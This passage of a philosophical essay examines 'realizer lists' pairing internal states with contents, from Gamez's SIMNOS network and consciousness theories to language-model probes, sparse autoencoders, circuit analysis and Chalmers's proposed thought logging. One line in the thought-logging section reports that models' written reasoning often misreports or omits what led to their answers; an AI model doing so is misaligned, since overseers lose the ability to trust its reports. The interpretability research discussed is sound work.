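The strongest links are probably sound if we accept the loose rule that a state represents whatever it carries information about. The threshold also allows much weaker links. If an input neuron and an internal neuron each fire in a fifth of the steps, they share 0.1 bits when the internal neuron fires about 52 percent of the times that the input neuron does. The internal neuron would then get an entry for light at a certain place, although almost half of its firings would occur without input there. Readers can apply a stricter standard because the file records the value for each link.

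However, the value doesn't show the direction of the relationship. A neuron that fired exactly when the input neuron was silent would also score 0.72, and its firing would indicate that there was no light. To tell the difference, a reader would need the probabilities the program used to calculate the mutual information.

A complete list is harder to make because the network has 2¹⁷⁵⁴⁴ possible firing patterns, or roughly 10⁵²⁸¹, too many to list. Gamez listed single neurons instead, which limits the list to 17,544 entries but leaves out any content that the network carries only in a combination of neurons. He did this to keep the illustration simple and suggested trying populations of neurons later. Injecting noise did solve another problem, because the network uses only a few of its possible states in normal operation and a list based on watching it would have missed the rest.

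Emotion is one of two more surprising omissions. It becomes active after the network sees red and stays active until the network sees blue, which helps the eye avoid blue. On Shea's account, its activity could well represent that something red has appeared. Gamez attributes its lack of shared information to the many connections within the layer, which keep it active whatever Red Sensorimotor does. The noise may also have contributed, because it fired red and blue neurons together and so constantly sent Emotion signals both to start and to stop.

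The other omission is Motor Cortex, which selects the eye's position. Gamez left it out of both tests because it receives no connections from other layers. But his definition of a representational state includes states connected to data leaving the system, and Motor Cortex determines that data. The list therefore omits representations that he could probably have found with one more test, injecting noise into Motor Cortex and looking for effects further along.

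The entries also don't fully distinguish different contents. Gamez gave all of Vision Input the same description, "Red / blue visual input", so a neuron that responds to red at the top left has the same label as one that responds to blue at the bottom right. The input neuron's number distinguishes them, but only for a reader with a diagram showing that neuron's position and the colour it receives. This is easy to fix, and Gamez presented the format as an example, not a finished standard.

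A deeper problem is that the network uses the same neurons for seeing and imagining. When neuron 412 fires, it may represent that something red is at the top left now, or that something red would be there if the eye moved. These are different contents, since one can be accurate when the other isn't, but the entry for the neuron is the same. Adding that Inhibition is inactive during seeing and active during imagining would help a lot, although the learned predictions also reach Red Sensorimotor while Inhibition is inactive. But the visual test found nothing that Inhibition represented, so an author who kept only representational states would delete the item that most helps distinguish the two contents.

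The test is also limited because its stimuli were random firings in Vision Input, with no cubes present. It can show that neuron 412 depends on neuron 3077, but Gamez relies on his knowledge of the robot's eye to link neuron 3077 to red light, and he would need still more to link red light to a red cube. Mutual information alone can only identify contents as basic as the pattern of light on the frog's retina. Tests with objects at different distances and under different lights would provide better evidence about content, but those are the tests that become unmanageable.

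### Drawing a Khepera's map

Even good entries are of limited use if people can't read them. Gamez found large XML files almost impossible to understand and suggested showing their contents in virtual reality. Two groups had already drawn the states of a much simpler machine, the Khepera.

As Gamez reports, Holland and Goodman (2003) programmed a simulated Khepera robot to follow walls and avoid obstacles. Software by Linåker and Niklasson sorted the robot's sensor readings and motor commands into a few typical combinations, called concepts. One might be "wall close on the right, both wheels turning equally". These concepts are much simpler than concepts in Evans's sense. The robot could then store a long journey as a short series, such as concept 3 for 40 steps and concept 5 for 6 steps. Since each concept includes both a movement and a set of distances, Holland and Goodman could retrace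 the journey on paper and draw the walls beside it, producing a map of the surroundings as recorded in the robot's memory.

Stening and colleagues (2005) added a network that learned to predict the next concept. By feeding the network's predictions back into it, they could make it simulate a journey while the robot stood still. They drew this simulated journey in the same way.

These plots show how the states fit together in space, which is hard to see from a list. But every reading in a group produces the same mark, so the plot hides any differences within the group. The plot alone also doesn't show whether the robot remembered a corridor or only predicted it.

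An earlier experiment by Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow also bears on whether such a list is complete. They blindfolded a simulated Khepera robot and let it steer by its own predictions of what its sensors would register. It behaved much as it did with its sensors on, but its internal units had very different patterns of activity. If it had the same contents in both cases, a list made only while the sensors were working would have left out the states that realized those contents when it was blindfolded. If the contents differed, similar behaviour is poor evidence that two states belong on the same list.

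### From a state to an experience

None of this shows that the network or a Khepera experiences anything. Gamez points out that a description of a machine's internal states describes its experience only if the machine is capable of experience and the particular state is conscious. Human brains have many unconscious states, and a conscious machine would probably have them too. So even a perfect realizer list for "there is something red at the top left" wouldn't show whether the machine sees red as we do.

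A theory of consciousness could answer both questions. But some of the factors that might matter, such as what a system is made of, are very hard to test. If surgeons replaced part of a person's brain with chips that did the same job, the person would behave as before and report the same experiences, whether or not the chips had changed those experiences. Gamez therefore addressed the question of whether a machine can have experiences at all with a scale that ranks machines by how closely they resemble human brains on such factors. People score 1, and the SIMNOS network scored 0.43. The scale only puts machines in order, so a score of 0.43 doesn't mean the network is 43 percent as likely to be conscious as a person.

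Gamez needed theories of consciousness to decide which of the network's states might be conscious, and he used those of Giulio Tononi, Igor Aleksander and Thomas Metzinger. Tononi's theory holds that consciousness is the capacity to integrate information, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate Φ for a set of neurons, one splits the set into two parts, fills one part with noise and measures how much information reaches the other, then repeats this in the opposite direction and adds the two results. Φ is the total for the split where this total is lowest, allowing for the sizes of the parts. Tononi attributes consciousness to the "main complex", the set with the highest Φ.

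An exhaustive search for the main complex would have taken about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years on Gamez's computers. The program instead grew sets from single neurons, kept each added neuron only if it didn't lower Φ, and abandoned sets that became too large. The best set it completed had 91 neurons and a Φ of 103.

Gamez turned Aleksander's and Metzinger's theories into similar rules and applied all three to a recording of just over 900 steps, or about nine-tenths of a second. During the recording, the network saw red, then blue, imagined eye movements, and looked back at red.

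| Theory | Gamez's rule for a conscious state | Neurons that qualify | Predicted experience during the recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tononi | the firing neuron is in the main complex | 91, including all of Inhibition and most of Emotion | none with any content |
| Aleksander | it shares information with both vision and eye commands | those in Red and Blue Sensorimotor | red and blue in an outside world |
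| Metzinger | its most integrated set includes a layer that feeds back into itself | almost all | all the active visual and motor information |

Combining Tononi's theory with the list of representations gives a surprising result. The neurons in the main complex that fired during the recording were all in Emotion and Inhibition, and the list gave them no content. If Emotion was left off the list by mistake, the resulting prediction about experience may be wrong too.

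The choice of main complex is also doubtful. The program dropped some sets that included Inhibition when they passed the size limit, and by then their Φ had reached 129. A longer search might have selected different neurons. Gamez also objected to relying on a single set when several overlapping ones had nearly the same Φ.

According to Tononi's theory, the network would normally choose and carry out its eye movements unconsciously. According to Aleksander's, it would choose unconsciously but be conscious while carrying out the movement. According to Metzinger's, it would also choose consciously. The amounts of consciousness are also hard to interpret. Aleksander's rule gives values from 0 to 1, while the other two give values of Φ. Nobody had measured Φ for a waking human brain, so there was no way to tell whether 103 was high or low.

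Researchers still don't agree on which theory of consciousness belongs in the last line of the XML entry. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, catalogues more than 40 theories and philosophical positions. Some tie consciousness to what a system does, and others to what it consists of. The same list of states could support very different claims about experience, depending on the theory used.

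### Mapping one formal description onto another

A decade later, in a 2018 book, Gamez replaced the XML entry with two separate descriptions, one of the experience and one of the physical state, and looked for a mathematical theory that connects them. In the chapter *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness*, Gamez calls the description of the physical state a *p-description*. It must determine unambiguously whether a certain structure is present in any sequence of physical states. A *c-description* is a formal description of a conscious state, and a *c-theory* is a compact rule that can generate either description from the other.

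Gamez invents an example in which a neuron's firing rate *r* goes with the brightness *i* of a single point of red light in someone's experience, according to the equation ln(*r*) = 2*i*. If the neuron fires at 7 hertz, the equation predicts a brightness of 0.97. If the person reports a brightness of 1.5, it predicts that the neuron is firing at about 20 hertz. The second calculation serves the same purpose as a realizer list, since it starts with an experience and gives the physical state that goes with it, and the same equation works for every brightness.

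A c-theory would also have to discriminate between experiences. If two different experiences had the same p-description, the theory couldn't generate the right one from it. If several physical states corresponded to one experience, the theory would have to generate all of them, which would raise the problem of completeness again.

"Neuron 412 is firing" wouldn't qualify as a p-description, because no definition settles whether an arbitrary object is a neuron. Biologists can recognise neurons because they know what to look for in an animal's brain. Gamez asks whether a neuron would still be a neuron without its nucleus, with a chrome skeleton and a resting potential of 100 volts. The same question applies to a simulated neuron.

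To develop a c-theory, researchers need systems whose experiences they can measure, and Gamez accepts only normally functioning adult human brains, whose owners can report what they experience. *Machine Consciousness* describes three steps for then applying the theory to a machine: measure its physical state, convert the measurements into a p-description, and use the theory to generate a c-description. No reliable c-theory exists yet. Even with one, we could at best be confident that a machine is conscious. We couldn't be confident that a machine isn't conscious, because some material or pattern absent from human brains might give it experiences.

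The book also undermines the earlier analysis of SIMNOS. Gamez now argues that consciousness can't depend on computations or patterns of information, because whether a system contains them depends partly on an observer's interpretation. A simulation on a digital computer is therefore very unlikely to be conscious, whatever its Φ. If that is right, the SIMNOS files probably contain no descriptions of experience. They may still describe contents, since the argument doesn't rule out unconscious states that represent something.

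The physical states in a c-theory also have to be intrinsic, so that an exact duplicate would have the same experience anywhere. We therefore couldn't add a machine's usual surroundings to the description, as we did to distinguish the wheeled robot that avoids walls from its copy that avoids stairs. If the two robots had experiences, a c-theory would have to give them the same c-description whenever they were in the same physical state, even if their states represented different things.

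## Lists made from trained neural networks

Researchers who study language models have made much longer lists than Gamez's. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how such a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what it has learned by studying its internal states. They don't use Chrisley's term, and most want to explain or control behaviour rather than specify contents. But they identify internal states by their contents, so we can read their results as realizer lists and ask how complete and discriminating the lists are.

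At each layer, a language model turns every piece of text into a vector *h* of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, *h* has 768 numbers, so a list of its states again has to consist of rules.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a content off a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a network that plays the board game Othello represents that there is a black disc on square e4. We would take four steps:

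1. Run the network on many games and record *h* at one layer after each move.
2. Label each *h* "yes" or "no", depending on whether there really was a black disc on e4.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from *h*. Usually this means finding weights *w* and a number *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is above zero when the label is "yes" and below zero when it is "no".
4. Test the probe on games that it hasn't seen.

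Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2023 experiment of this kind in which Kenneth Li and colleagues read the state of the Othello board from a network's activity. In the terms used for the wheeled robot, "*w*·*h* + *b* is above zero" is an entry on a realizer list. This one entry covers infinitely many states, and someone can apply it without knowing anything about Othello.

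Probes rely on the loose rule that a state realizes a content if it carries information about it. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise say that informational theories explain why probes are relevant to mental representation. But the network may never use the information that a probe finds, and the probe may detect something other than the intended content. *Representation in large language models* discusses probes meant to detect whether a network represents a sentence as true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated sentences, the probes did badly, even after training on the positive versions of the same sentences and on other negated ones. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in only some sets of sentences, so a list entry based on them would be unsound.

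Step 2 also requires someone to state the content before the search for realizers begins, so a probe can't discover a content that nobody has thought of. The circularity objection therefore applies fully to probes.

### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders don't need anyone to choose the contents in advance. Researchers turned to them because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes "neuron 412 is firing" a poor entry. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations:

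*f* = σ(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

The first line encodes the activations *h* as a new vector *f*, which usually has many more numbers than *h*. The function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second line computes *ĥ*, an approximation of *h*, from the few that remain. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h* while keeping few numbers in *f* active. Each number in *f* is called a feature and has its own direction, the pattern of activations it adds to *ĥ*. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it, or ask a language model to do so.

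Chalmers describes the best-known example, a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

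Training doesn't assume any theory of content, since it only requires the features to rebuild *h*. Labeling a feature by what activates it applies the information rule, while amplifying the feature applies a different rule, based on what the state does. The method therefore groups the states before identifying their contents, which is how a list could avoid the circularity objection.

The sorting can't separate contents that always occur together, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about any method designed only to rebuild the activations. Suppose a network has one direction, *p*, for "wall close on the left" and another, *q*, for "room to turn right", and that both are always active with the same strength *z*. Together they add *zp* + *zq* = *z*(*p* + *q*) to the activations. A single feature with the direction *p* + *q* rebuilds this perfectly and uses one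 active number instead of two, so training favours it, and the autoencoder's list has one entry for the network's two separate states.

### Changing a state and watching the behaviour

Researchers can find out what a state does by intervening on it and seeing how the network's output changes. They can set some activations to zero, replace them with their average, or copy in their values from when the network processes a different text (called patching). A state is listed as realizing a content if it has the right effects on later processing and behaviour.

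Combining an intervention with a probe gives better evidence than either alone. In the Othello experiment, the researchers changed activations that the probe classified as a black disc on e4 into ones it classified as a white disc. The network then produced moves consistent with a white disc there. So the state carries information about the square that the network uses.

The effects of an intervention can be narrower than the content we want to attribute. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located activations that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then edited the network so that it said "Rome". The edited network also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers notes that prompting it with "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". We would expect someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome to connect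 Rome with the tower as well as the tower with Rome.

Intervening on a state can also have a large effect when the state has nothing to do with the content. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small language model on questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed a steady signal from these neurons, much as our robot needs a charged battery, so the 27 percent drop is not good evidence that they help represent, say, that Paris is the capital of France. On Wilson's distinction,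 they might belong in a total realizer, but they are a poor choice for the core.

### Different lists from the same data

If a sparse autoencoder found all of a network's features, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same activations in the same order, so that only the random initial weights differed.

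The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them up so that paired features were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoding or decoding directions, and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 percent.

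Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in each, or roughly 11,500, still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label accurately predicted when it would be active. The closest feature in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

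An autoencoder produces entries for thousands of contents at once, so a feature found in one autoencoder can be missing from another for two reasons. The second autoencoder may have no entry for that content, such as country names in court citations, or it may cover the same cases with a different combination of features. Leask and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by adding a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checking whether the smaller one rebuilt the activations better. If it did, the feature supplied information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rebuilt them worse, it was now representing the same information twice.

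Researchers trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. The one with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in the smallest autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smallest autoencoder's error rose by 0.589, about twice the increase in the larger one's. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smallest autoencoder, so the smaller lists leave out some contents.

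A larger autoencoder can divide up the same contents differently instead of just adding entries to the smaller one's list. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it then needs only one active feature at a time. "Something blue" has one entry on the first list and three on the second, and each of those three is also an entry for a shape. Both lists can be correct, but a reader who expects one entry per content will misread the second.

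To see whether this happens in practice, they trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the labels of such parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns are approximate.

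Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They conclude that no size of autoencoder is likely to provide such a set, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also states that autoencoder features aren't the only way to divide up a network's activity.

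### What stays the same between runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. About 52 percent of the features had a match in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 percent had one in no more than 5 percent. On average, a feature had a match in three quarters of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and autoencoder sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoding directions.

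Removing the features that recurred across runs did much more damage to the rebuilt activations, and to the model's predictions, than removing four times as many unstable ones. Many unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words. So a list from a single run probably contains most of what the network relies on, even if thousands of entries would differ in another run. More training didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent.

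Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the space of activations in every run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with known features. Of 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. For these 20, it would be better to list the plane than any directions in it.

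They also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the resulting features still received labels that predicted their activity well, although few features recurred between runs. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that an entry is sound.

Planes and curves may be especially important for contents that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl, and that those for days of the week form a loop. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed the model's output gradually, so the shape affects what the model does. An autoencoder can represent such a surface with a few features that are active together, or with features that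 each respond to a small patch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders do a mixture of both. They expect different training runs to produce different patches, because many ways of dividing the surface work equally well.

This bears on the argument from colour, that people can see far more shades than they have concepts for. A list of labelled patches divides the surface at arbitrary points, but a rule that gives positions on the surface could cover every shade, even those without names. Such a rule would specify only how Llama represents colours, which it learned about from text.

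### One network, thousands of explanations

Each feature is a single entry in a list. To explain how a network does something, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network responsible for a certain behaviour, and then say what each unit in the circuit represents. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation would pass the field's own tests, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

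One network had two layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

Like Shagrir's three-level gate, a neuron can count as OR or as AND depending on where we divide its activations into 0s and 1s. The count of 45,543 interpretations excludes those that differ only in swapping 0 and 1.

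Interventions didn't determine which algorithm a trained network used to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues wrote two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. To test a match, they copied in the values that those neurons had for another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

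I wouldn't treat the 85 circuits as 85 realizers. A circuit that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not be doing so when the network is intact. The many interpretations of a single circuit are more worrying, because they give the same states different contents, and the tests can't distinguish between them.

The numbers also grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different but think someone would have to show why. They also suggest that having many explanations may not matter if we can use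 each one to predict and control the network's behaviour. This reply doesn't work for a realizer list, because the list is meant to specify which content a state has, and 536 equally good answers do little to specify it.

Later papers find the same variety in language models but disagree about what it means. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and concludes that the different circuits do the same job, which would make them like alternative entries on one list. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven of the choices an analyst has to make and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable, in which case some of the lists must be wrong about what the network does. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that even replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

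Yavuz tested for alternatives directly in three small language models. The models answered questions that require an intermediate step. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", a model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and patched in the values they had when the model was asked only who the main character was. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

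Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common each did so. If realizers are identified by their effects on behaviour, a list that named only one of these subsets would be incomplete. However, patching in values from an unrelated question typically removed 85 percent or more of the preference for the right answer. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from representing Simba, and some of the subsets may not realize that content.

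### Coarse lists and fine lists

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured two properties that resemble completeness and discrimination. They gave five language models six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the 10% of the model's units that mattered most. The list for the task contained every unit that was in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, and once with single neurons.

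They first measured what share of the units important to a typical example were on the task's list. Then they disabled every unit on the list and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling other tasks' lists. The table gives the results for one of their two methods of finding the important units.

| Units on the list | Share of an example's important units that the list covers (median) | Extra accuracy lost from disabling the task's own list |
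| --- | --- | --- |
| Large components | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The lists of components cover most of what matters but hardly distinguish one task from another. The lists of neurons distinguish the tasks much better but leave out nearly everything that matters in any one example. Lowering the threshold in the wheeled robot's entry had a similar drawback, but adding the register solved the problem there. Li and Subramani tried features from sparse autoencoders on one model and got results much like those for neurons.

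The analogy has limits, because being able to add isn't a content. Two tasks may also share components because they use the same representations, in which case the overlap isn't a fault in the lists. But the lists' dependence on the choice of method is harder to explain away. The two methods' lists of components for the *same* task had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the first method's lists for two *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

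### Chalmers's thought log

Most of these lists pair internal states with concepts or tasks. Chalmers wants to pair internal states with beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the proposition, it matters whether the system treats it as a fact or as a goal. A system might believe that banks often deny loans to a certain group, or it might aim to bring this about.

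Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would take in facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its environment, and produce a running list of the AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers also suggests "mechanism logging", which would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. A log with both would pair a sentence describing each attitude with something close to a list of its realizers.

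A complete log may be impossible. A system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests recording only the active or most important attitudes. Current methods each fall short in other ways:

- Interventions like the one on the Eiffel Tower deal with one fact at a time, which someone has to choose beforehand.
- Training a probe requires knowing the truth about whatever it is meant to detect. This is easy for an Othello board but hard for most of what a language model discusses.
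- Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, but they mostly find concepts, and the published work doesn't clearly find goals or probabilities.
- Models that write out their reasoning do so in sentences, but what they write often misreports or omits what led to the answer.

To get from concepts to propositions, Feng and colleagues (2024) used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name the network had linked to which country. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only for kinds of fact that the researchers had prepared for.

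Chalmers also sees a difficulty in choosing a rule for assigning content. A rule based on information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. One based on use works better for those concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate. If content depends on a system's surroundings, as the Twin Earth example suggests, the log also needs facts about those surroundings. Chalmers suggests instead logging only "narrow" content, which depends on the system's internal states alone. For example, the log could contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

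Thought logging is mainly for contents that a sentence can state, while Chrisley wanted a method for contents that no sentence states adequately. Chalmers also allows for the second kind. The log could include a mouse's map-like representation of places, and it might need new notation for propositions that our language can't express. For perception, Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter the experience of redness, which resembles self instantiation, or specifying redness mathematically, which resembles a rule that gives a position on Bhalla and colleagues' colour surface.

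Chalmers doesn't suggest using the mechanisms to specify the content. In a log with one column for states and another for sentences describing their content, content realization would be what remains when we have to leave the sentence column blank. More than half of the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet already have this form, because nobody could interpret them. We can say exactly when such a feature is active and could refer to "the content that Claude has in virtue of this feature". Some of these features may be accidents of training, which we could test by checking whether they reappear in other runs and affect what the model does. But passing both tests wouldn't show that a feature has a content. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, the same neuron had the largest effect on every question, including a second set of ten, but showed no sign of representing anything about any of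 the cities.
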